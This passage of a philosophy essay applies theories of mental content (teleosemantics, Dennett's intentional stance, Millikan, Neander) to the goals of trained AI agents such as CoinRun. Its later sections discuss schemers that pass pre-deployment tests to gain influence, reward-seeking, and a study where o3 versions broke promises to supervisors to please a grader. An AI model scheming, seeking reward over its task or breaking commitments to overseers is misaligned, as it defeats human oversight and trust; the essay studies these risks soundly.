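In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Teleosemantics seems to imply that Swampman has no beliefs or desires because he has neither evolved nor learned anything, which critics think is absurd. Davidson accepted that Swampman has no beliefs or desires, at least until he has spent some time interacting with the world, since a new replica cannot recognize friends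 it has never met.

Some defenders try to weaken the intuition that Swampman has thoughts. The conference paper *Teleosemantics and Swampman* cites Dretske's example of a whirlwind that assembles a duplicate of his Toyota. The duplicate's fuel gauge has no function, so according to Dretske it doesn't represent how much fuel is in the tank. But a driver who found the car could still rely on the gauge, and critics make much the same point about Swampman.

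In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau argues that imaginary cases are irrelevant to teleosemantics because it is a discovery about the actual world, like the discovery that water is H₂O. He used to say that a good theory could overrule our intuitions about Swampman, until a student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would then be all right to kill Swamppeople for meat. Papineau agreed that it would clearly be wrong.

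We ordinarily identify water by its role, as the colourless, tasteless liquid that we can drink, and chemists found that H₂O fills this role. A thirsty traveller in an imaginary world would drink another liquid that filled it, but that doesn't show the chemists were wrong. Similarly, we ordinarily identify desires by their role, and Papineau claims that in the actual world states with a history of selection fill it. We would care about Swampman because he had states that played this role, and Papineau's theory even allows us to call them desires.

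This reply works only if such cases stay imaginary. Papineau accepts that a few actual exceptions might not matter, just as chemists can allow for heavy water, but many exceptions would refute the theory. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been many. Whenever a new kind of representation evolved, some animal was the first to have the state in question. Suppose a mutation gave an animal a state that responded to snakes and made it flee, and its offspring inherited the state and fled in the same way. Teleosemantics implies that the state represented snakes in the offspring but not in their parent.

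Papineau could perhaps accept this, since selection has to start with something it has not yet selected, and the exception lasts only a generation or so. The two networks are harder to dismiss, because anyone with the right software could make them and both have a history of training, so Papineau cannot treat either as a Swampman. Both networks have a state that steers them to the right-hand end, and if a goal's role is to steer behaviour, that state plays the role in both. Yet his theory may imply that the first network's goal is the coin.

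### Goals as the best interpretation

Interpretationists such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that others can interpret as rational in the light of those beliefs and desires (*AI Wellbeing*, 2025). Davidson also thought that the content of a belief depends partly on what caused it, so he could deny that Swampman had beliefs. Dennett's version comes closer to being independent of the past.

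Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a method of prediction that he calls the intentional stance:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. This will mostly consist of truths that it has had a chance to learn and that matter to it.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do whatever would further those desires if its beliefs were true.

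For Dennett, any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict with this method has beliefs and desires, and their contents are the ones we attribute in the most predictive interpretation. He anticipates the objection that the method works for everything. We could predict that a lectern will stay put, for example, by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put, so the interpretation gives us no new predictions.

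On this view, the two CoinRun agents have the same goals, since the same interpretation is best for both. If an agent wanted the coin, we would expect it to stop at a coin in the middle of a level. We could explain why it runs past by adding that it believes the coin is at the far end, but Dennett requires a special explanation for a false belief, and this coin is visible on the screen. It is simpler to say that the agent wants to reach the right-hand end. But if the network just pushes right and jumps over obstacles, describing it that way predicts its runs equally well, and attributing a goal to it adds as little as attributing one to the lectern.

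Accounts that ignore history may have to treat some accidents as meaningful. The online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* gives the example of gas particles that happen to spell "1+1=2". If something can have meaning just because its present structure looks designed to match the facts, the gas seems to make a true statement about arithmetic. Dennett could reply that Swampman does a great deal that an interpretation could predict, while the gas does nothing further.

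### Whether goal-directedness is objective

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned a similar idea into a measurement. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given outcome than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n options, the score is the average of

log₂ q(a) − log₂(1/n),

where q(a) is the probability that the assumption gives to the option the system chose. Suppose a mouse always turns left towards some cheese when it could have turned right. The assumption that it is after the cheese predicts this with certainty, so the mouse scores log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1. A mouse that turns at random scores 0.

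Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such scores cannot be objective, because they depend on how the investigator chooses to model the system and its goals. In some of their examples, the mouse is in a maze where its choices make no difference. If there is no cheese, or if every path ends in a black hole, wandering at random looks the same as pursuing a goal. But this shows only that these mazes are bad tests. We can find out more by putting the mouse in a maze where its choices matter, and Rajcic and Søgaard agree that such technical problems are easy to fix.

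They have a better argument about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or just to stop being hungry. Experimenters can rule out some of these by changing what is in the maze. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that experiments could in principle identify a goal completely, but only if the agent saw everything relevant, pursued its goal optimally and generalized perfectly, and the experimenters were free to design its environments. They doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions.

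Their own results illustrate the difficulty. They asked a language model to reach a goal square on a grid, and some grids contained a key that opened nothing. In these runs, the model reached the goal 98.9% of the time but picked up the key 17% of the time, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. The model may have wanted the key a little, or wrongly treated it as something it needed.

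Two descriptions of a goal sometimes fit everything a system would ever do. Dennett says there is then no fact about which is correct, but that the lack of such a fact is objective. So the mouse's goal can be indeterminate without depending on who is watching. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that investigators have to choose which goals to test for. But once they have chosen a goal and a set of mazes, how well that goal predicts the mouse's behaviour is not up to them.

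Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance, and they concluded that networks don't encode goals directly. This is weak evidence, because a network that sorts data points has a task but need not be pursuing a goal. Different networks can also do the same task with very different weights, so comparing weights across networks may miss something that researchers could find by studying one network closely. Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate location of the goal, from their language model's internal activity. But the prompt had specified this goal, so their result doesn't show that researchers could find a goal learned in training.

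### Content that depends on future corrections

Interpretationists ask what a system is disposed to do, whereas Buckner asks what it is disposed to learn. On his forward-looking theory, a representation is about whatever error-correcting learning would probably make it track better in its present environment, if learning changed it at all. For example:

1. An animal sees a plastic decoy and takes it for a duck.
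2. Because of what it has learned about ducks, it expects feathers and quacking.
3. The decoy doesn't quack, so the animal's prediction was wrong.
4. The animal learns to give more weight to quacking, and is less likely to make the same mistake again.

The animal's representation was already about ducks when it made the mistake, because such corrections lead towards ducks. Similarly, when Buckner's three-year-old daughter called a tiger a "big kitty", she was already thinking of cats, since she could be expected to learn the difference.

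The learner has to detect its own errors. If an outside supervisor judged whether a duck was present, the theory would also have to explain how the supervisor's judgements came to be about ducks.

Buckner's theory concerns representations rather than goals, but we can apply it to the pattern that guides the CoinRun agent. Suppose researchers scatter the coins and continue training with the same reward for touching them. Runs to the wall now bring less reward than the algorithm predicted, and over many updates the agent may learn to head for coins. If these updates count as corrections, the pattern was already about the coin before they occurred, and the agent's first runs past it were mistakes.

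One difficulty with this verdict is that Buckner thinks simple reinforcement learning produces only a more basic kind of content, and his theory requires learning from failed predictions about what the system will perceive. A CoinRun agent with a world model that kept learning to predict the next picture might qualify. But the coin and the wall always appeared together in training, so the model may have represented them as one thing. Buckner cites William James, who doubted that we would distinguish cold from wet if everything cold were wet and everything wet were cold. Once the coins were scattered, the model's predictions would fail, and it might learn to represent the coin and the wall separately. Buckner allows for such splits, but they would not show that the original representation was about the coin rather than the wall.

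The second difficulty is that the content assigned to an agent's goal depends on what the agent would be rewarded for next. If the two identical networks continue training on scattered coins under their original rules, the first learns to chase coins and the second keeps running to the end. If someone swaps the rules, the second learns to chase coins and the first keeps running to the end, so the contents of their goals presumably swap too. Similarly, a rule that rewarded gems would make the pattern about gems. Buckner could call the gem case a change of content rather than a correction, but he would have to explain why learning to chase coins is different.

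The result is clearer if the weights are frozen, because the agent will then run past coins forever, like a frog that never learns to ignore pellets. Buckner denies forward-looking content to systems that cannot improve even with plenty of evidence of their errors, and says we should credit them only with what they can discriminate at their best. The pattern could still represent the wall in a more basic sense, but not the coin. On his theory, researchers can therefore change what a network's states are about by switching off the training algorithm, without changing any weights. Butlin, by contrast, thinks a frozen agent keeps the goal it got from training.

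*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argued in 2026 that an AI system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that its parts get their functions by contributing to this. Some philosophers, such as Goldstein and Levinstein, instead base the functions of language models on their training.

### What history explains and what dispositions explain

The two networks differ in why they run to the right. If the engineers had scattered the coins during training, the first network would probably have learned to chase them, while the second would still have learned to run to the end. Someone who knew how both networks would behave in every possible level could predict all their runs without knowing about this difference.

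In practice, nobody has such complete knowledge, and history can help fill the gaps. Papineau imagines someone using an old bicycle as a spinning wheel. If we know only that it can spin cotton, learning that it was built as a bicycle helps us understand why it spins it awkwardly. Similarly, researchers who know that the coin was always beside the wall in training have good reason to test the agent with the coin somewhere else.

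History can also settle what a representation is about when it fits two things equally well. According to *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Davidson's idea of a certain tree is about elms if he formed it from elms, even if it matches beeches equally well. Swampman has the same idea in his head, but nothing makes it about elms rather than beeches.

But a system's history can be a misleading guide to what it will do. Someone who knew only that the first network had earned its points by touching coins would expect it to stop for a coin in the middle of a level, when in fact it would run past the coin.

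## Which effect in the chain is the goal

Even if a system's history determines what it wants, that history contains more than one candidate for the goal. A state that selection has preserved usually has a chain of useful effects. The state that makes a frog snap at a fly helps it catch the fly, which fills its stomach, which puts nutrients into its blood, which helps it leave offspring. The steam on Nora's windows was easy to dismiss because it did nothing to preserve desires like hers. We can't dismiss any of the links in the frog's chain for that reason, because each one helps explain why frogs still have the state.

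Trained agents have chains like this too. For a CoinRun agent that its developers go on to use, the chain runs as follows:

1. The agent moves right.
2. It touches the coin.
3. The game pays out a reward of 10.
4. The training algorithm strengthens the weights behind the agent's moves.
5. The developers deploy the finished network, which means that they put it to use.

### The lungs and the heart

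In a 1995 paper, Neander suggested a way to single out one link, and Papineau applies it to desires in *Is Representation Rife?* The link is an organ's peculiar function, which is the effect for which it is directly responsible. For example, the lungs and the heart both have the function of getting oxygen to the muscles, so either could be at fault if the muscles run short. But putting oxygen into the blood is the lungs' peculiar function, because a failure to do that is the lungs' fault, and circulating the oxygen-rich blood is the heart's for the same reason.

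Papineau identifies a desire's satisfaction condition with its peculiar function. On this view, sexual desire is for sex, not for conception or offspring, because those also depend on other organs.

The lungs oxygenate the blood by changing the air pressure inside them, so one could ask why changing the pressure isn't their peculiar function. Neander answers that a part's peculiar function is its immediate effect in the most detailed description of the body that still treats the part as a single unit. The pressure changes belong to a more detailed description, which divides the lungs into their own parts.

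Neander's test is good at excluding the later effects in a chain, but it can exclude too many. Suppose Nora posts her aunt a birthday present and the parcel gets lost. The post office has failed, but Nora's desire has not, so by this test the desire's peculiar function was only to get the parcel posted. Yet she wanted her aunt to have the present. Papineau could restrict the test to cases where everything else is working, but that would let the later effects count again, because if the heart is working, a lack of oxygen in the muscles does show that the lungs have failed.

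Schulte (2019), in *Naturalizing the content of desire*, argues that naturalists are not justified in assuming that some version of this approach will succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites him as doubting that Papineau's solution fully removes the indeterminacy.

A better way to find out what Nora wants is to see what she does when her beliefs change. If she hears that the postal workers are on strike, she may drive the present over herself. Someone who only wanted to post a parcel would still go to the postbox. We can get this evidence because Nora's desire can combine with different beliefs to produce different actions.

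### Why the frog has no single answer

Papineau came to think that the chain problem has a determinate solution only in creatures organized this way. Frogs apparently are not organized this way. One channel of visual information guides a frog's snapping, another helps it avoid obstacles, and a third makes it jump away from threats. Damage to the visual system can disrupt one of these abilities without affecting the others.

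Neander's test implies that the peculiar function of the frog's prey-catching system is to catch flies. But the frog's signal is equally part of a larger system that fills the stomach, and of a still larger one that digests the food. Papineau concludes that the signal means "fly" to the first system, "stomach-filler" to the second and "nutrient source" to the third. He once thought that a frog that stops snapping when it is full has a simple drive with a definite aim. He gave up this view because the drive's aim would also depend on which system we have in mind.

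He admits that human beliefs and desires would become just as indeterminate if we treated them as parts of larger biological systems. To get determinate contents, we have to insist that only their place in the belief-desire system counts. Nora's parcel suggests a reason for this restriction, which can otherwise look like a stipulation. Together, her beliefs and desires are enough to explain why she changes her plans when the post stops running.

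### Applying the test to training

The last three links in the CoinRun agent's chain are reward, the strengthening of the weights, and deployment. Each depends on something outside the network, so a failure at any of them does not by itself show that the network has failed. Reward depends on the game's scoring code. The training algorithm strengthens the weights, and a bug could leave them unchanged after a perfect run. This strengthening also corresponds to reproduction in biology, since it is how training preserves whatever led to reward. Deployment depends on the developers, who may shelve an excellent network because they have run out of money.

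But when one of the first two links fails, because the agent doesn't move right in a training level or doesn't touch a coin it could have reached, the fault is normally the network's. Neander's test therefore rules out reward, strengthening and deployment, but it doesn't determine whether the goal is moving right or touching the coin.

Whether anything else can choose depends on how the network works.

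| Design | How it chooses moves | Which link is the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive policy | It responds directly to the picture | No single answer, as with the frog |
| Planner with a stored goal | It searches for moves whose predicted outcome matches the goal | The outcome that the search tests for |
| R-Max | It adds up the rewards it predicts | Receiving reward |
| Planner with learned values | It searches for outcomes that it has learned to value | Whichever link acquired the value |

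A planner with a stored goal is more like Nora than like the frog, because its route depends on its predictions as well as its goal. But Papineau describes an integrated system as one in which the same beliefs serve a range of desires, so a planner with a single goal fits that description only in part.

Steve Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* discusses the last design in the table. He imagines an agent with desires and a demon that edits them. The demon stands for the training algorithm. It doesn't understand the world or the agent's desires, and when a reward is larger than the agent expected, it makes whatever the agent is thinking about more desirable. The agent and the demon together maximize reward, but the agent alone pursues whatever the demon has made desirable, so the goal again depends on which system we mean.

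Byrnes lists several influences on which link gets the credit. The algorithm may favour signals that come slightly before the reward, which would exclude the reward itself. It may also favour simple sensory signals over abstract ideas. And the first good predictor tends to keep the credit. A child who learns that sweets predict a pleasant reward may later learn that certain brain signals predict it equally well. But by then the reward is no longer surprising, so the brain signals don't become desirable.

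### Whether trained agents want reward

Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that pursue reward for its own sake, though many people expected advanced agents to do so. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without getting reward. Someone who was a reward optimizer about pizza, for example, would rather have the reward signal without the pizza than the pizza without the signal.

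Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as those for recognizing rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out what the button does, but it has never earned a reward by thinking about reward, so training has given it no reason to press the button itself. One could object that an early thought about reward might have been strengthened by accident. Turner replies that the same could be said of a thought about blue walls, if the room happened to have them.

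One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a certain place, selection for reward is equally selection for reaching that place. He is right that selection alone doesn't favour the reward link in the chain over the one before it, but it doesn't favour the earlier link either. His case therefore depends on the further claim that the robot was thinking about rubbish when it got the rewards.

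Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the behaviour with the most reward, but Turner points out that they assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive. If they applied to people, anyone would eventually travel across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

Turner later restricted the argument to methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization, which trained the CoinRun agent. Critics reply that programs that plan by predicted reward, such as R-Max, are important exceptions. Turner also allowed that intelligent agents might come to value reward to a lesser degree, and said that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. That case is less favourable to him, because a language model has read about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins, and so may already have thoughts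 about reward that training could strengthen. Turner has since accepted this, although he still doubts that reward will become such a model's main aim.

### Which motivations training selects

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, suppose that an AI could aim at any effect in the chain and ask which aims would survive training. They treat a motivation as a pattern inside the AI that favours actions the AI expects to lead to some result. On their model, training selects a motivation to the extent that the resulting behaviour gives that motivation more influence over what the AI does in deployment.

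Several kinds of motivation do equally well by this standard. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) divides some of them into narrower types, and together the two essays cover the whole chain.

| Kind of system | What it aims at | Corresponding link |
|---|---|---|
| Kludge | A mixture of narrower results that together earn high reward | Moving right or touching the coin |
| Reward-seeker | Reward in the current episode | Receiving reward |
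| Return-seeker | The later reward that determines how far training strengthens one action | Strengthening the weights |
| Influence-seeker | Having influence in deployment | Deployment |
| Schemer | Something that deployment would help it achieve, such as long-term power | Beyond the end of the chain |

The difference between reward-seekers and return-seekers comes from the way training assigns credit. In basic reinforcement learning, the algorithm strengthens an action at time t in proportion to its return,

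G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …,

where each r is the reward at one step and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an agent can have 10 points now or 12 points in 30 steps. A reward-seeker takes the 12. For a return-seeker, they are worth only 12 × 0.99³⁰, or about 8.9, so it takes the 10. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, the two behave identically.

Training can also favour an aim for something outside the chain. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an AI that wants a high number in the log file where its rewards are recorded. If the best way to raise the number is to do the task well, training will strengthen this aim. If the AI learns to edit the file directly, the aim no longer helps it survive training. The number is like the steam from Nora's kettle, except that an agent could want it.

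All these systems can behave alike in training, so we have to judge which is most likely on other grounds. A reward-seeker can apply one aim to every task, while a kludge needs a new component for each new kind. Schemers are more likely in one respect, because almost any long-term goal would give an AI a reason to seek deployment, so many different goals could produce one. But a schemer also has to work out that reward serves its goal. If training never gives it a reason to do anything except seek reward, it may lose that extra reasoning and become a reward-seeker. Developers then select again by testing models before deploying them. These tests may eliminate obvious reward-seekers but not schemers, which have a reason to pass.

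The behavioral selection model doesn't predict which of these will prevail. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that an AI's own reflection, which the model leaves out, might be the main influence on what the AI ends up wanting.

These possibilities are awkward for a theory that relies on selection history, because a kludge, a reward-seeker and a schemer could earn the same rewards for the same actions, and the history of those rewards would not distinguish their goals. The schemer is the hardest case for Papineau because its goal may never have been achieved in training, in which case achieving it can't explain why training kept the desire. He could reply that this desire, like any other new one, combines concepts that got their contents elsewhere, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply would have to be worked out in detail.

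### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A language model's response to a change in its beliefs might reveal whether it wants reward, much as Nora's response to a postal strike might reveal what she wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders want. The documents had to mention both the grader and the leaders, because a model that knew only what the grader rewarded might assume that the developers wanted the same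 thing.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete a coding task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The 9% is more informative than the 87%. The late version usually broke its promise even before it had seen the documents, so the 87% could just reflect a wish to finish the task. But when it thought honesty would earn reward, it mostly gave up the task, even though it believed the company's leaders wanted it done. That is close to the choice in Turner's definition. Both copies read about honesty, so while so much reading about it may have made the model more honest in general, this doesn't explain the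 gap between them.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, company leaders and even an invented European law. The models' choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the other parties. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that some models use an internal representation of the grader to choose what to do, which the CoinRun agent could not do.

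These results are evidence that the late versions of o3 cared about the third link in the chain, the grader's approval, at least in these tasks. They don't show whether the models wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to a later effect, and Højmark and colleagues say their measure does not separate the two.

One way to separate them is what Redwood Research calls an honest test. Developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training process in an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should accept, even if it expects the developers to cancel its deployment as a result. An influence-seeker or a schemer has a reason to refuse. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and a model that developers have punished for accepting may learn to refuse.

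## When the intended goal and a proxy coincide throughout training

In CoinRun, the level generator put the coin next to the wall in every training level. Neither leads to the other, so they don't form a causal chain. If training is a kind of selection, can it select for one of two outcomes that always occurred together?

### Selecting for size and getting green balls

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to argue that when two properties always occur together, a process can select for just one of them. The toy is a tube containing several shelves, with holes that get smaller from the top shelf to the bottom. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, only the green balls reach the bottom. Sober calls this selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because a ball's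 size gets it through the holes and its colour makes no difference. A small red ball would also reach the bottom, but a large green one would not.

A list of the balls at the bottom would not show that the toy sorts by size rather than color, since every ball on it is both small and green. We know this because we can see the holes. Sober's distinction therefore depends on how the process works, including what it would do with balls that aren't in the toy.

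In 1990, Jerry Fodor objected to teleosemantics using a case in which two properties always occur together in a creature's surroundings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he supposed that all the flies around frogs were small, dark, moving things and that all the small, dark, moving things there were flies. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so either phrase describes what the frog's detector is for. If a state's content depends on which description we choose, teleosemantics has not shown that natural facts determine that content.

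This objection is too strong as a claim about every pair of properties that occur together, since the toy selects for size however we describe the balls. It works better when both properties helped. Frogs could catch their prey because it was small, and could live on it because it was nutritious. Artiga notes that philosophers often answer Fodor with Sober's distinction, but denies that it solves the problem. The distinction rules out properties that didn't contribute, such as the colour of the balls, but leaves every property that did.

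In CoinRun, reaching the wall at the end of each level seems to have played no part in causing the reward. Touching the coin triggered the reward, and touching a coin in the middle of a level would have produced the same amount. On a causal reading of "selection for", training therefore selected for touching the coin, and reaching the wall was only correlated with it. Moving right did help cause the reward, because it took the agent to every coin it touched, so it counts as a means to the coin on the causal reading.

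### The hoverfly's rule

Some rival descriptions differ only in cases that never arose, so asking what helped in the past may not seem to exclude them. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, discusses an example from the flight of hoverflies. A male hoverfly hovers in one spot and darts after almost anything that passes, including pebbles and distant birds, because occasionally it is a female. He doesn't fly straight at her but turns so as to intercept her. Females are all about the same size and fly at about the same speed, so he can rely on a fixed rule:

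turn = angle of the image on his retina − (1/10) × the image's angular velocity ± 180°.

If the image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, the rule gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, which is a turn of 130°.

Suppose that no ancestor ever met a female whose image crossed his retina clockwise at between 500° and 510° per second. Under what Millikan calls the quoverfly rule, the male uses the formula except in that range, where he stays put. This rule fits every successful chase in the history of the species, and so does the rule of always using the formula. Millikan argues that hoverflies nevertheless have the purpose of following only the rule without the exception, because the exception adds nothing to the explanation of their ancestors' success. Similarly, a red, fur-lined coat keeps its owner warm because it is fur-lined, and its colour is irrelevant.

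She would say the same if every hoverfly had a blind spot for those speeds. They would all behave as the quoverfly rule requires, but staying put when a target moved at those speeds would never have helped an ancestor to mate. On her view, even the uniform behaviour of a healthy species does not settle what its purpose is, so an agent that always runs past coins might still have the purpose of reaching them.

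Millikan admits she assumes that the exception really is an addition to the simpler rule. Her title refers to a puzzle of Saul Kripke's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Someone who has never added numbers larger than 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the sum of small numbers but 5 for larger ones. Nothing she has calculated so far rules this out. David Lewis replied that some properties are more natural than others, and that quus is a less eligible meaning because it is "worse by a disjunction". Paul Boghossian objects that he sees no notion of naturalness that covers both the properties of physical things and mathematical functions. Millikan leaves the defence of natural properties to others.

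Her test excludes goals like touching the coin except on Tuesdays, or only if there is a wall beside it. But she can't use simplicity alone to decide whether the goal is the coin or the wall, because neither is the other with an exception added. She has to ask which of them explains the agent's success. Her remarks on learning suggest that it is the coin. She says that the goals of learned behaviour are the reliable causes of reinforcement that the animal's learning has homed in on, and in CoinRun the coin, not the wall, caused the reward.

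The agent could also acquire the purpose of moving right. Millikan describes rats that avoid any taste they encountered shortly before falling ill. If a rat eats soap and then happens to catch an infection, it acquires the purpose of avoiding soap, even if soap is harmless to rats. The rat's learning mechanism is supposed to produce that rule from that experience, whether or not the rule serves the larger purpose of avoiding poison. A training algorithm similarly turns reward into a tendency to repeat whatever came before it, including moving right. An agent that runs past a coin would then be like a hoverfly chasing a bird. The hoverfly correctly follows its rule for turning but does not do what the rule is for, which is to catch a female.

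### What keeps the properties together

Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows why we can't choose between rival contents by adding up benefits. He imagines a creature called Democritus with a detector that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby and makes Democritus eat it. Most such things are peaches. Suppose the detector has switched on ten times, nine times for peaches that each added 2 units of fitness and once for a toxic berry that reduced fitness by 1. If the detector is for finding peaches, it has had nine hits that added 18 units and one false alarm that took away 1, for a total of 17. If it is for finding orange round things, it has had ten hits that added 1.7 units on average, also for a total of 17. The second description counts the berry as a hit instead of a false alarm, but the effect on Democritus's fitness is the same.

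Martínez also doubts that information can settle the content of the hoverfly's detector. Millikan excludes fertility from that content, as she excludes infections from the frog's, because she thinks the animal receives no information about it. But suppose that 1% of passing objects are females, 90% of females are fertile, and half the objects that set off the detector are females. When the detector fires, the chance that a fertile female is present rises from 0.9% to about 45%. By an ordinary measure of information, the detector carries information about fertile females too.

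Martínez proposes that the detector represents a whole cluster of properties instead of just one property from the list. In Democritus's environment, being orange, being round and being nutritious go together because peaches grow into trees that bear more peaches. Philosophers of science call a group of properties that some mechanism keeps together a homeostatic property cluster, and here the cluster is the kind *peach*. Larger mechanisms might keep the same properties together along with many others. If the whole Earth regulated itself like an organism, for instance, the cluster might include the planet's iron core. Martínez therefore chooses the mechanism that keeps the fewest properties together.

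Artiga objects that some represented properties, such as redness, do not seem to belong to any cluster of this kind. He also thinks Martínez's method fails to rule out the patterns of light that a peach casts on the eye as content. Artiga starts instead with the properties we must mention to explain how the users of a representation succeeded. He then picks the one that best explains why the others occur together. Honeybees collect water to cool their hives, and they succeed because it is liquid, it evaporates and evaporation cools things. Being water explains all of these, so the bees represent water. Sometimes no property best explains the others. Real dragonflies eat mosquitoes, aphids and leafhoppers, and being one of these does not explain being another. Artiga accepts that the content in this case is something like "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper".

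Both proposals are about what simple states describe, but we can apply them to the pattern that guides the CoinRun agent. On Martínez's proposal, the level generator is what keeps the coin and the wall together, if a few lines of code can count as a mechanism. The pattern would then represent a kind of place, the end of a level with a coin beside a wall. Once researchers move the coin, the levels no longer contain a complete example. His proposal doesn't determine whether a coin alone or a wall alone is closer to that kind of place.

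Artiga's account favours the coin over the wall. The reward did not depend on the wall, so the wall should not be on his list of features that causally explain success. This causal requirement excludes the wall before Artiga's own addition is applied. If both the coin and the wall were on the list, the content would have to include both, because neither explains the other.

The two solutions work best for natural kinds. Peaches are orange and nutritious for reasons that have to do with peaches, and those reasons will probably hold in other orchards too. But a correlation in training data may hold only because of how someone assembled the data.

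### What the updates depend on

The mathematics of training shows how complete the tie can be. Let τ be a trajectory, the full sequence of situations s and actions a in one run of the game, and let R(τ) be the reward it earns. Training tries to increase the average reward E[R(τ)] by changing the weights θ. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the game's responses. The weights affect only the agent's actions, so the game's responses drop out of the calculation, and the direction of greatest improvement is

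E[Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · R(τ)].

This is the policy gradient. It resembles the update for a single action, but with R(τ) in place of the advantage A. The reward function enters the formula only through R(τ).

Suppose R₁ pays 1 point for touching the coin and R₂ pays 1 point for reaching the spot at the right-hand end. In every training run, the agent earns 1 under both rewards if it gets to the end and 0 under both if it dies on the way. Replacing R₁ with R₂ therefore changes no term in the sum, so the updates are identical. The same holds for Proximal Policy Optimization, whose formula is more complicated but also uses only the numerical rewards. This is why the two CoinRun networks with different rewards ended up with the same weights.

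The argument shows only that the finished weights contain no trace of which reward function the engineers used. There can still be a fact about which one they used, just as the toy can have holes that a list of green balls doesn't record.

A few levels that separate the two goals break the tie. Suppose the game rewards the coin and puts it somewhere other than the end in 2% of levels. An agent that always goes for the coin scores 1 per level. An agent that always heads for the end might still bump into the coin in 30% of the levels where it is elsewhere, so its average is

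0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.986.

In general the gap is p(1 − c), where p is the share of separating levels and c is the chance of hitting the coin by accident. Here the gap is 0.014, so the coin-seeker does better in about 14 runs per 1,000. Training now slightly favours going for the coin over going to the end. Langosco and colleagues found that even 2% of separating levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

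A gap this small may still leave the proxy in place, because real training rarely finds the best possible policy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general result about this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose that training can stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. If the share of separating levels is no larger than ε, at least one of those policies pursues the proxy everywhere. With ε at 0.02, training could stop at the end-seeker in the example. If the coin is away from the end in every level after training, the end-seeker's average score falls to 0.3 while the coin-seeker's stays at 1. The theorem establishes only that training can stop at a proxy-seeking policy, because it leaves out whatever makes networks more likely to learn one policy than another.

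Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show how to give the gap more weight in training. They define an agent's regret in a level as the best possible average score there minus the agent's own. The end-seeker has no regret when the coin is at the end, but an average regret of 0.7 when the coin is elsewhere. An adversary that keeps choosing the levels with the most regret will therefore give the end-seeker almost only separating levels. An agent that comes within ε of the best result against such an adversary is guaranteed to come within ε of the best score in any mixture of the same levels. The guarantee assumes that engineers can train on separating levels and that the reward in those levels is correct.

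### What breaks an exact tie

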